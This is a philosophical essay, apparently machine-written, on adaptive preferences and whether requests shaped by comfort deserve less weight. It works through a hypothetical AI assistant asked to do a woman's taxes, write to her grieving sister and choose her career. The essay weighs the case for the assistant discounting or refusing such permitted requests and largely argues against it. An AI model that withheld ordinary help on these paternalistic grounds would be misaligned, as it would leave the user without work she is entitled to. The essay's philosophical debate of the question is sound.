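# Adaptive preferences formed under comfort as grounds for discounting requests for help

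## What adaptive preferences are and why they are discounted

An adaptive preference is one shaped by what a person has been able or unable to have. Philosophers and economists use the term mostly for the preferences of people who have lived with too little for so long that they have stopped wanting more, such as a labourer who never thinks of asking for equal pay or a villager who takes foul water for granted. A government that relies on what such people say they want will not improve their situation. Many writers on justice have therefore concluded that some wants, however sincere, should count for less when a society decides what it owes its members.

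The definition covers wants shaped by abundance as well as by hardship. Someone who has long had everything done for her may ask for help that a person with a different past would not think to request. Whether her past is a reason to take her requests less seriously depends on why the argument for discounting works in cases of hardship.

### Wants that follow possibilities

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1982), used the story to criticize utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that yields the most total welfare. Many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they want, and on that measure the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he became convinced that he would never get them,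 so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Elster has in mind a narrow process that takes place, he writes, "behind my back". Wanting what one cannot have is hard to live with, and the mind relieves the strain by giving up the want. This differs from a Stoic or a Buddhist noticing his own frustration and choosing to want less. The results also tend to differ. In a disappointing marriage, a man undergoing the first process may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, as the fox does with the grapes, while a man who chooses to change his desires may cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. The fox's response tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require.

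Learning can change preferences as well, and here Elster looks at what happens when the circumstances change back. Take a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he has learned something about city life, a return to the farm will not by itself undo the change. If he has merely got used to the city, it will. Elster treats this as a sign and no more than that, since addiction can also change a preference for good. He sets wishful thinking apart too, because a wishful thinker misjudges the facts, whereas someone with an adaptive preference revalues them. (By that standard the fox of the French version, who believes that ripe grapes are green, is not a clean example.)

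Because it is usually impossible to watch a want being formed, Elster proposes a test that is easier to apply. He admits that he has no general criterion for an autonomous want, one that is properly the person's own, and his test rules out only one defect, which is that necessity shaped the want. A want to do something passes if the person is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows both. Someone who goes to church where attendance is voluntary passes the test. Where the law compels attendance, a contented churchgoer may be sincere, but the test cannot rule out that necessity shaped her want. A second, weaker way to pass is to want many things that are out of reach. This shows that a person's wants do not in general shrink to fit her options, which is some evidence that her other wants were not formed that way either.

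A want that passes the test may still result, Elster says, from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms". He also does not think the test carries over neatly from freedom to welfare. People are always free to go without most of the things they consume, so the test excludes very little. In those cases he relies instead on likelihoods. The smaller the range of options, the more likely it is that the range has shaped the wants. Even when the range is large, he allows some suspicion of a person whose favourite among the things she can have is also her favourite among all things.

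Elster tentatively adds a formal condition. If a person's preferences are autonomous, a change in the options available to her should never reverse her strict preference between any two options. She may become indifferent between options she used to rank, or start to prefer one of two options she was indifferent between. A fox who gives up on grapes, for example, has no reason to reverse his preference between raspberries and strawberries. Elster's example of a reversal is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to rank being a guard above even his old freedom, and being a prisoner last.

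### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Elster's larger case is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it raised people's wants faster than their means. The new townspeople want still more industry and would not go back to the village, yet they are less satisfied than villagers were before industrialisation. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction across people must conclude that the change was for the worse. Elster thinks this cannot be right. He argues that some loss of contentment is worth bearing if people stop fitting their wants to their social position; otherwise, a government could deal with its social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He concedes that the pursuit of material goods turns at some point into "enslavement to addictive preferences", but not in the early stages of industrialisation.

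The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion by asking the more practical question of how to tell who is badly off. A person who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score well on happiness if they have "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies", as Sen puts it in a line that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If so, satisfaction figures will be most misleading about the people who have been poor the longest.

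Sen's best-known evidence is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, 1949). The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports Sen's figures in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Among widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tend to be worse off than most people in both health and nutrition.

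The gap is enormous, but the survey recorded what people told an interviewer, so it is weaker evidence of what the widows wanted than of what they said. A widow may have felt quite ill and thought it useless or improper to say so, in which case her preferences had not adapted at all. Nussbaum notes in the same chapter that women under oppression often say one thing in public and another to those they trust. Her contrast between the widows' answers and their real condition also relies on what is true of Indian widows in general. Sen's point about measurement still largely holds, because a health service that sent its doctors wherever people complained would have sent them to the men, whichever explanation of the widows' silence is correct.

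Sen's remedy is to judge how people fare by what they are able to do rather than by how satisfied they are. He calls actually doing or being something, such as eating well or taking part in politics, a functioning, and a real opportunity to do or be it a capability. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who starves both lack the functioning of eating well, but only the person fasting has the capability. The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, judges people's lives by their capabilities, so it counts a person's inability to get enough food as bad in itself, whether or not the person minds.

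How often people adapt in this way is less certain than the examples suggest. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they took it. But David Clark, writing about poor countries, found that the evidence "only provides limited support" for the adaptation argument. These findings give some reason to believe that people adapt, but not much reason to assume that a particular person has done so without looking at their case.

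### Which adaptations to discount

Adapting to circumstances is not in itself a defect. *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (Teschl and Comim, 2005) compares the philosophers' critique with psychological research on how people adjust, and concludes that adaptation can be good as well as bad and that the critique took a narrow view of it. Nussbaum makes the same point against Elster. Children who would like to fly like birds drop the idea and are probably better off for it. She also cites her own former wish to be the best opera singer in the world. A short man who gives up on professional basketball has done just what the fox did with the grapes, and no sensible person would urge him to keep wanting it.

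Nussbaum argues that a serf who does not aspire to political equality, unlike the basketball player, has given up something that people have a right to. Elster's account cannot distinguish the two cases because it describes how a want came about and leaves out what the want is for. Nussbaum seems right, and if she is, the history of a preference is never enough to discount it. One also needs a view about which goods are so central that a person's indifference to them should not settle the matter. Serene Khader builds such a view into her definition, which counts a preference as adaptive only if it is at odds with basic flourishing, a minimum level of the goods that any human life needs.

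Two of Nussbaum's cases illustrate adaptive preferences. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in India that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She accepted both arrangements as the way things were, and did not complain or spend time wishing for something else. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with women who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Nussbaum visited after a government programme to raise their awareness. When she asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." They were washing more often, keeping flies off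 their food, and pressing the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Jayamma's case is harder to interpret. She judged that protest would get her nowhere, and she may have been right. Khader warns, in Robeyns's summary, against treating an obstacle in someone's surroundings as a fact about her psychology, and explaining Jayamma's silence by her psychology could be that mistake. Nussbaum's evidence for something deeper is that Jayamma did not seem to see the arrangements as wrong, which is different from seeing them as wrong and hopeless. The women of Andhra Pradesh make a stronger case because their attitudes before and after the programme can be compared, although the account of their earlier attitudes comes from the women looking back after the programme had taught them how to describe that time. What they wanted afterwards is less open to doubt. Nussbaum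 observes that people who learn to read do not ask to become illiterate again, and she puts a lot of weight on the fact that these women would not choose to go back.

Nussbaum uses cases like these to develop a position between two extremes. The first, subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes and adds them up. It is motivated by respect for people, but it implies that the women of Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until they began to demand it. The second, which she calls platonism, holds that people's desires are irrelevant and that only an independent argument can show what is good for them. It treats injustice as a serious problem, but it gives no weight to whether the women are glad to have the water.

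Some economists have tried to avoid the choice by correcting people's errors. John Harsanyi proposed counting a person's "true" preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew all the facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum accepts that more information helps, but she objects to the last condition. Jayamma was not obviously misinformed about her wages or careless in her reasoning. Anyone who says she was in the wrong state of mind must also say that habituation to inequality is a bad state to choose from, which is a judgement about justice rather than a correction of error.

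Nussbaum makes the judgement openly. She draws up a list of central capabilities that every citizen should have, including bodily integrity, literacy and political liberty. In settling a society's basic principles, she would deliberately discount a habitual preference to do without something on the list, but count an equally habitual preference to have it. Desire has a smaller role, as a check on the list itself. She had given property rights little room, but gave them more after hearing how much Indian women cared about holding land in their own names. Scandinavian colleagues persuaded her to include a relationship with animals and nature. Some South Asian participants thought this a romantic luxury, and she is less confident about the item because informed people continued to disagree about it.

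### From giving people more to giving them less

In all of these cases the critic sets aside a person's contentment to give her more than she asked for. None of the women in Andhra Pradesh lost anything they wanted. Richard Holton, in his preface to *Sour Grapes*, the book in which Elster took up the argument again, says the fox would have done better with the grapes. The goal is also capability and not functioning, so the women remain free to ignore what they receive, and an unused tap does little harm if the critic has misread them.

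This is also how Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism, which means substituting one's own judgement for another person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is theirs to decide. She separates the choice of basic entitlements, where mistaken desires should not be decisive, from how people live once they have them. They may then act on their desires, even mistaken ones, as long as they do not harm others. Her theory therefore gives an official grounds to build a well that no one requested but, as it stands, no grounds to refuse a citizen's request because he disapproves of how the citizen came to want it.

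Discounting a request is a further step, which means giving a sincere request less weight than it would otherwise get, whether by lowering its priority, delaying it, or refusing it outright. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to pampering and may be unusually discontented when it stops, but she does so to show that satisfaction is a bad measure, and she does not say what anyone should do about their requests.

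An invented example will help to keep the question concrete. A woman has lived for ten years with an AI assistant that can do almost anything at negligible cost. One week she asks it for three things:

- (a) to file her taxes;
- (b) to write to her grieving sister in her name;
- (c) to choose her next career.

She is an adult of sound mind and she means all three requests. The assistant would do each job competently, and no one else would go short of help because of it. Ten years ago she might have asked for none of this, or only for help with the tax return, a chore that many people would gladly hand over whatever their past. The letter also affects her sister, who will believe that she wrote it herself. The choice of a career will decide how she spends much of her remaining life, and few matters are more clearly hers to decide. Anyone who thinks the assistant should hold back on any of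 the three needs a reason other than the resources it would use.

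## The case that comfort distorts wants as deprivation does

Nussbaum remarks that privileged people may be unusually discontented when their pampering stops, right after she discusses the survey near Calcutta in which widowers complained about their health far more than widows did. The remark fits the widowers, many of whom had presumably lost the person who cooked for them and nursed them. Widows may have understated their troubles and widowers may have overstated theirs, but the survey doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

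Nussbaum gives the idea that comfort distorts wants one sentence and does not develop it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, as she relates, compared husbands to feudal lords, who get used to being superior just as their vassals get used to being inferior. Mill wanted husbands to lose their privileges mainly because the privileges were unjust to their wives, rather than because comfort had spoiled the husbands. Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, says that past wealth, like past deprivation, can shape people's expectations and so make their satisfaction a poor basis for judging who is well off, but this is a point about measurement. Anyone who wants to argue that a comfortable person's request should count for less has to build the case from works with other purposes, and can do so in two quite different ways.

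### Demands that rise with comfort

Upward adaptation is getting used to having more, so that a person takes for granted what once pleased her and resents losing it. This could be used to argue for discounting her requests for help.

1. People who have had something for a long time stop noticing it, and feel its absence as a loss.
2. How strongly a person complains about lacking something therefore depends partly on what she is used to, and not only on how much she needs it.
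3. When a deprived person complains little, this is a reason not to infer that she needs little.
4. The same reason applies when habit makes a complaint stronger instead of weaker.
5. So when a comfortable person complains a lot, or asks insistently, others should not infer that she needs a lot.

The work on deprivation already contains the logic of this argument. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) separates desiring a thing from valuing it. A person can want something without valuing it, or want it more strongly than she values it, and Sen would find it baffling if she inferred from the strength of her desire that she must value the thing highly. He is thinking mainly of the poor, but the distinction does not depend on how much a person has.

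In the same lectures Sen sets out a case that matches upward adaptation closely, although he uses it only to separate two meanings of the word "utility". A person has a modest bundle of goods, A, in one period and a better bundle, B, in the next. She prefers B to A throughout, but in the second period she gets less satisfaction out of everything. If U₁ is her satisfaction in the first period and U₂ her satisfaction in the second, the order may be:

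U₁(B) > U₁(A) > U₂(B) > U₂(A)

She starts with A and gets U₁(A). Later she has B and gets U₂(B), so she is less satisfied even though she prefers B to A. If she then lost B and had to live on A again, she would get U₂(A), the lowest of the four utilities, although A used to suit her well enough. A helper who knew only how satisfied she was would conclude that she needed more help after her life improved than before.

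Her tastes stay fixed in this example, but in life comfort often changes what people want as well. Easterlin argues in *Income and Happiness* that aspirations tend to grow along with income. In *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, Witt (2016) explains how new wants might arise. People are born with some needs, such as those for food and affection, and the need for food stops driving a person once she has eaten enough. But if she regularly consumes something neutral at the same time as something rewarding, the neutral thing becomes rewarding too, which Witt calls an acquired want. A woman who turns to an assistant whenever she faces a task she dreads could in this way come to like turning to it, and begin to do so for tasks she never dreaded.

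Witt concludes that growing consumption does not necessarily leave people better off, particularly when they can already spend a lot. He also argues that once someone's preferences have changed, whether she is better off depends on whether we judge by her old preferences or her new ones, and he considers that choice arbitrary. A critic of comfort who wants to hold a woman to what she would have asked for ten years ago therefore needs some reason to trust her earlier preferences more, other than that they came first.

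The economist Tibor Scitovsky tried to use psychology to explain why a comfort hurts to give up when it no longer gives pleasure. In *The Joyless Economy* (revised edition 1992, first published 1976), Scitovsky set out to explain why Americans felt that something was missing after thirty years of growth had almost doubled their average real income. The economist Robert Frank's foreword summarises the book's central distinction between comfort, which is a state, and pleasure, which is fleeting and occurs on the way from discomfort to comfort, so someone who is never cold never has the pleasure of getting warm.

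The opponent-process theory may explain why losing a comfort hurts. Pugno notes in *Addiction* that Scitovsky took up this theory, which holds that a strong feeling sets off an opposite one that grows with repetition. As a result, a drug pleases the user less over time and going without it hurts more. A comfort that worked the same way would be barely noticeable until it was gone. However, Pugno treats harmful addiction as a third option beside comfort and creative activity, so the theory may describe drugs such as heroin better than comforts such as central heating.

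There is also evidence that people overvalue what they have even before they have had long to get used to it. Nussbaum reports the legal theorist Cass Sunstein's discussion of the endowment effect, which is that people value an item more when they own it and might part with it than when they could buy it. This supports the claim that having something makes its absence feel like a loss. But the effect is not specific to the privileged, because a poor man presumably overvalues his one good coat in the same way.

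Scitovsky writes in his later preface that Swedes, Norwegians, Swiss and West Germans were about as well off as Americans but used less than half as much energy per head. If so, equally prosperous people did without much of what Americans would have called necessary. He only presumes that a taste for comfort explains the difference, and the figures cannot separate its effect from that of, say, longer distances between home and work.

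Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a complaint is weak evidence of need, not that the need is small. A widower whose wife always cooked may complain accurately that he cannot feed himself properly, because that comfort kept him from learning how. Discontent can also be useful. Graham, in *Adaptation amidst Prosperity and Adversity*, starts from the observation that some destitute people report being happy and some very wealthy people report being miserable. In the World Bank's *Is happiness an obstacle to economic progress?*, she asks whether we want "happy peasants, or frustrated achievers", and credits the achievers with progress. She imagines Guatemalans being more satisfied with their health care than Chileans, and doubts that a contented country would ever improve its hospitals. By the argument above, the Chileans' complaints would be poor evidence that their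 system is the worse one, though every complaint might still be accurate.

The argument from upward adaptation matters most when a helper must choose between people. A clinic that gave appointments to whoever protested loudest would favour patients used to prompt attention, so it has good reason not to allocate them that way. When help takes almost no effort or resources and nobody else is waiting, the helper does not need to know how great the need is, and weak evidence of need is hardly a reason to refuse.

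### Powers that fade without use

A person who has gone a long time without needing to use her own abilities may also stop wanting to use them. This adaptation to passivity supports a separate argument.

1. Using one's own powers, such as judging, planning and caring for others, is a central part of a good human life.
2. These powers weaken when a person does not use them, and so does her wish to use them.
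3. Someone who has long left her judging, planning and caring to others is therefore likely to want to do little of it herself.
4. Her want is then a habitual preference to do without a central good, and others may discount it as they would discount a serf's indifference to political equality.
5. So a request for help that would leave such a power unused deserves less weight if this habit is what lies behind it.

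This is closer to the original critique than the argument from upward adaptation. The person has plenty of most things but lacks something central and has stopped minding. In that respect she is more like the women of Andhra Pradesh, who did not think of themselves as malnourished, than like the complaining widowers.

The second premise comes from Mill, who argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used", and that people use them only when they make a choice. Someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom gets no practice in working out what is best or in desiring it. Mill thinks people who always do what is usual end up incapable of strong wishes of their own. This loss of desire makes the worry one about adaptive preferences and not just about lost skills, because a person who has only lost a skill may still miss it.

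Mill imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, even people as stunted as he believed his contemporaries to be. The automatons in this example replace people rather than serve them, so it doesn't settle what would become of someone who owned one. But it does show that Mill cares about what sort of people we become by doing a job, as well as about what gets done, so he would not be satisfied to hear that a machine does the job equally well.

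In his later *Utilitarianism*, Mill calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant". Neglect alone can kill it, and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company give them no occasion to exercise it. They then take to lesser pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or still enjoy, not because they have compared the two and prefer the lesser. On this account, people who have lost the capacity for nobler pleasures would not enjoy them even if they became available again.

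Yet Mill is mainly describing people who lack the time or opportunity for anything better, and a woman with an AI assistant has more time than before. For comfort to do the same damage, it would have to remove the occasions for using an ability while leaving the time to use it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner describes how this could happen in a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page. Relief from something unpleasant strengthens the action that brought it, as when a person who is cold learns to light a fire. Skinner observes that people in the West now escape even the mildest annoyances, so few of their actions are strengthened this way, and he calls the resulting complaint "libertas nervosa". By his reasoning, if an assistant removes each annoyance, the only action strengthened is asking the assistant. Skinner's account is a diagnosis rather than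 a finding, but the mechanism is at least specific to comfort.

Scitovsky describes a different obstacle, lack of skill. He thinks that boredom drives people as powerfully as hunger does, and that the best harmless remedies, such as science, art and games of skill, usually take the most practice to enjoy. Reason's *The Joyless Economy* (1977), a review of the first edition, explains that novelty pleases most when mixed with the familiar, so a person has to know something about music before she can enjoy new music. Someone without the skill chooses an easier pastime, soon finds it boring, and has no way of knowing what she is missing. Her low opinion of the harder activity is honest but quite possibly mistaken. The reviewer was sceptical at first, but the chapter on culture removed most of the doubts.

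Scitovsky's evidence supports only part of the argument. It gives a reason to think that people undervalue demanding activities when they lack the skills for them. But he attributes Americans' lack of these skills to a Puritan tradition, the work ethic and the schools, all of which existed before the comfort did. He also left the factual chapters unchanged from 1976 because he had no newer statistics, though he noted his impression that American tastes had since changed. *Rationality, Joy and Freedom*, Sen's essay on the book, draws from it an ideal of rationality as critical self-reflection. If that is the right lesson, a comfortable person may mainly lack an occasion to reconsider her wants, which a helper could offer her without refusing her anything.

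The first premise also has a weakness. Nussbaum accuses Elster of a "somewhat romantic preference for striving", and someone who objects to passivity could easily deserve the same criticism. If effort were good in itself, washing clothes by hand would be better than using a machine. The argument is plausible only for abilities that matter for some further reason, such as the ability to plan one's own life, which Nussbaum counts among the central capabilities. Even then, because Nussbaum's goal is the capability and not its use, a woman who can plan her life but prefers to let someone else do it has everything the theory promises her. On that theory, passivity becomes a loss only when she loses the ability to plan or can no longer take the planning back.

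### Judges who have known both

Mill thought experience could settle whether using one's powers is better than being comfortable without using them, though this can look like a matter of taste. By his test, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. If they would put up with more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is better in kind. He thought it plain that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied. If a fool disagrees, Mill thought, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

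On this test, the contentment of someone who has always had servants is weak evidence about the worth of doing things for oneself. People who have known both and choose comfort are harder cases. Mill discusses young enthusiasts who sink into indolence as they get older. He believes they had already become incapable of the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower ones. That may be true of many of them, but it makes it very difficult for a higher pleasure to fail his test, because anyone who chooses the lower one is treated as no longer qualified to judge.

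The woman with the assistant is a voter of this kind. She wrote her own letters and made her own decisions for years before she had it. A critic who claims that her abilities have weakened needs evidence other than her preference for leaving things to the assistant. For example, she might have sat down to write to a friend and been surprised to find that she couldn't.

Critics also call the test elitist. In practice, the judges are people with the leisure and education to acquire a taste for poetry or philosophy, and people tend to think well of whatever they have spent years learning. Mill lends support to this objection in *On Liberty* when he calls the few people whose experiments in living are worth copying "the salt of the earth". One could fairly suspect him of labelling the pastimes of his own class higher. The suspicion matters more when the conclusion is that somebody else should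 go without help.

Mill can reply that he does not think most people are born incapable of the higher pleasures. He blames their occupations and company, and sees no reason why everyone in a civilised country should not have enough education to take an intelligent interest in the world. This is a good answer to the charge that he despises ordinary people, but it does not remove the worry that the judges favour what they happen to know.

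Nussbaum has better judges, women who would not go back to illiteracy or foul water. They can hardly be defending the habits of a privileged class, since they lived longest in the condition they reject. She also considers women who leave jobs to return to traditional lives at home, and women who return to the veil. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted having given up veiling but vehemently refused when a political lobby asked her to help make it compulsory. Nussbaum argues that women like her want to live differently without taking the choice away from anyone.

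These cases answer the charge of elitism fairly well, but they also limit what the test can prove. They indicate that people who have gained an important ability want to keep it, not that they want to use it every day. Many people who have both filled in their own tax returns and paid an accountant to do it are glad to pay the accountant, and there is no need to suppose that their abilities have declined.

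### Wants that suit the supplier

A want can also be suspect because of who gains from it. Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, a critique of advanced industrial society, calls a need false if particular social interests impose it on a person in order to repress him. He counts as false most needs to relax, have fun and consume what advertisements recommend. Satisfying them may be very pleasant, but he calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness" if the pleasure stops people from seeing what is wrong with their society. In his view, a false need remains false however completely a person has made it his own, and only the vital needs for food, clothing and lodging, at the level the culture can provide, have an unqualified claim to be satisfied.

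A critic could use this theory to discount almost any want. If a person's sincere endorsement of a want counts for nothing, she has no way to show that the want is her own. Marcuse sees the problem and asks what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are true and which are false. He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, "but only in the last analysis", meaning once they are free to give their own answer. In his view, their answer is not their own as long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, but no tribunal can justly decide for them either.

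That leaves nobody to judge in the meantime, and Marcuse admits he finds it hard to see how people in this position could free themselves. His theory gives a reason to change the conditions under which people form their wants, but it does not justify refusing a particular person's request on the ground that her need is false.

Ruan (2026) raises a similar suspicion about AI in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. Ruan argues that this evidence gets weaker when the system that serves a person's choices also shapes them, because an AI system can become highly effective at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow. Galbraith (1958) raised this worry about consumer goods in *The Dependence Effect*. Ruan also describes a danger related to passivity. An AI delegate might faithfully pursue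 the goal a person has given it while gradually reducing her capacity to revise that goal, and so to ask for anything else.

Ruan offers a theory and does not measure how often this happens. But the theory gives a person more grounds for defending her preferences than Marcuse's does. Its criteria are whether she has real options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change her aims. The more power a system has over her preferences, the stronger the safeguards Ruan wants, including disclosure, ways to contest and reverse what the system does, and measures of well-being that do not rely on how much she uses it.

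Much of the suspicion therefore falls on whoever supplies the help. An assistant that has run a woman's affairs for ten years has helped to form her wants, so a long record of granting her requests is poor evidence that the help did her good. It is less clear that the assistant should start refusing. A company that earns money from her requests has an obvious motive to encourage them and little motive to turn them down, so the profit motive gives less reason to distrust the assistant's refusals than its eagerness to help. The refusals could still be mistaken, and she would be the one harmed.

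### The three requests

The tax return offers little support for the view that comfort distorts wants. After ten years without doing one, the woman might be more upset at having to do it than the job deserves. That would matter if the assistant had to choose between her return and someone else's, since it should not decide by who was more upset, but it does not have to choose. Filling in the form also doesn't exercise any ability central to her life, and most people who have both done their own returns and had them done would probably share her preference. The one thing she might lose is enough understanding of her own money to notice a mistake.

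Both arguments have some force in the case of the letter to her sister. If she says that she cannot find the words, that is weak evidence that she is unable to write it. Most people find it hard to write to someone who is grieving, and ten years of never struggling over a letter could make this ordinary difficulty feel like an inability. The argument from passivity is more serious here, because comforting a sister is a way of caring for her, and if the woman no longer wants to do that herself, she has lost something that a well-written letter will not replace. But the request alone does not prove that she has lost it. People sent printed condolence cards long before AI assistants existed, often because they were afraid of saying the wrong thing. It would help to know whether she still telephones and visits. Her sister will also be deceived about who wrote the letter, but that is a separate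 objection, and it would be just as strong if the woman had never used an assistant before.

The argument from passivity is strongest when the request is to choose a career. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, while one who chooses for himself has to observe, reason, decide and hold to his decision. Few other requests would leave so many of the woman's abilities unused. Ruan's worry also applies, because if years of the assistant's suggestions have shaped her idea of a good job, she may not be able to tell when it has picked a bad one.

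All this assumes that she is asking because she has lost the habit of deciding. She may instead be asking because the assistant knows far more than she does about which jobs are open and what they are like, and she may intend to overrule it if she dislikes the answer. She could word the request the same way in either case. A better guide than the wording would be whether she can say what she wants from her work, and whether she has ever turned down one of the assistant's suggestions.

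## The case that the critique applies only to deprivation

Most definitions of an adaptive preference require it to have formed in bad conditions. They would exclude the woman with the assistant, whose preferences formed when she had plenty of almost everything. If those definitions are right, a critic who discounts her requests because comfort shaped them has dropped the requirement that made discounting reasonable.

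### What the definitions require

Khader's definition, from her 2011 book on women's empowerment, sets three conditions, and a preference has to meet all of them:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. It formed under conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. The person might give it up after examining it and living under better conditions.

The last of these is an exposure test, since it concerns what would happen to the preference if the person saw something better. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions cause the preference, because she does not want to portray the people who have it as mere victims. A critic of comfort would therefore have to prove only that the woman's life with the assistant was bad for her in the relevant way, not that the assistant produced her wants.

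The tax return fails because nobody's basic flourishing depends on filling in a form. The letter and the career come closer. Caring for other people and planning one's own life are plausibly among the goods that any human life needs, so someone who handed over all of her caring or all of her planning might fall below the minimum. Handing over one letter would not put her below it, and neither would handing over one career decision if she can still reject the answer. Both requests could still pass the exposure test, though. For example, she might want to keep writing to her sister herself after doing it for a month.

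The condition about where the preference formed excludes both of them. Deprivation in Khader's sense need not mean poverty. A rich man's wife who may not study or go out alone lives in conditions that are bad for basic flourishing, however well she eats. But the woman with the assistant has spent ten years well fed, free and with time to spare. The exposure test also assumes that we know which conditions are better. Nobody doubts that the women of Andhra Pradesh were better off with clean water. For the woman with the assistant, the better conditions would have to be ones with less help, and the two sides disagree about whether less help would make her better off.

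Other definitions include a similar requirement. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* says that development workers and political philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that forms under oppressive circumstances and seems to perpetuate the person's own oppression. The paper then argues for a narrower definition. A mother who cannot feed her ten-year-old daughter marries her to a man with money. She knows that child marriage is harmful and does not think the marriage good, but she expects her daughter to die otherwise. Under the paper's definition she has no adaptive preference, because her choice comes from a lack of options and not from a psychological trait that makes her decide irrationally or without the facts. It would be a mistake to attribute her choice to such a trait, and a milder form of that mistake is easy to make about the letter. If the woman asks for it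 in a week when her own child is ill, her request is evidence about that week and hardly any evidence about the previous ten years.

Nussbaum asks whether a person has stopped wanting something they have a right to simply as a human being. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti always thought the abuse was bad, but she saw it as part of a woman's lot and did not think she had rights that her husband was violating. Nussbaum considers this a shallower adaptation than Jayamma's, because Jayamma did not even think her treatment was bad. She says women in Jayamma's position have to come to see both that their situation is bad and that they are entitled to a better one.

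It is hard to say what the woman with the assistant would discover at either stage. She has a right to be able to plan her life, but she doesn't give it up by asking someone else to pick her career, just as a person who skips an election doesn't give up the right to vote. Nobody owes her the help she asks for, but that doesn't count against her. Nussbaum's test is aimed at people's willingness to go without what they are entitled to, and most ordinary wants are for things that nobody is owed, such as opera tickets.

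A third kind of definition, which goes back to Elster, needs no list of goods. On this definition, a preference is adaptive if the person favours an option because something limited the set she could choose from. Ten years ago the woman could write to her sister herself, ask a friend to help, or send nothing. She can still do all of these, and can now also give the job to the assistant, so her new set of options contains the old one. Every set is limited somehow. As Begon (2015) notes in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, all our preferences are in a sense adaptive, because we all take into account what we can reasonably expect to get. The definition therefore needs a baseline, and if the baseline is her own past, the woman's options have increased.

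The table gives the verdicts, on the assumption that ten years of ample help do not themselves count as bad conditions.

| Condition | Tax return | Letter to her sister | Choice of career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with basic flourishing | No | Only if she has largely stopped caring for people | Only if she has largely stopped planning her life |
| Formed under conditions bad for flourishing | No | No | No |
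| Might change after scrutiny and better conditions | Unlikely | Quite possibly | Quite possibly |
| Gives up something people have a right to have | No | No | Only if she cannot take the decision back |
| Favoured because her options were limited | No | No | No |

Nussbaum's test less clearly depends on deprivation. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, points out that Nussbaum never says it does, although her examples all involve deprivation. Terlazzo uses herself as an example. She grew up in a family and a community that expected girls to go to school. Suppose she nevertheless came to believe it morally wrong for women to attend. If only the content of a preference matters, hers is adaptive despite her advantages. If deprivation matters as well, hers is not adaptive, but the same belief would be adaptive in a woman whose parents had kept her at home.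 Terlazzo thinks this second reading would insult a woman already harmed by deprivation, because the state would trust the privileged woman to judge her own good and distrust the deprived one, although they hold the same view.

Begon reads Nussbaum as judging preferences by their content. She cites Nussbaum's discussion of the videos made by SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, to show poor women what they could do. Nussbaum says we would not call it progress if the videos taught women to hide in the house all day. On this reading, a settled indifference to planning one's own life is as suspect in a rich, comfortable woman as in a poor one. But a critic who relies on this reading is objecting to what the woman wants, so how she came to want it, including her ten years with the assistant, no longer matters to the argument.

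### Adding options and withholding help

When deprived people ask for too little, the remedy is to give them another option, such as a water tap, which they can ignore if they don't want it. Comfortable people who supposedly ask for too much can't ignore the remedy in their case, because it takes something away by refusing their request.

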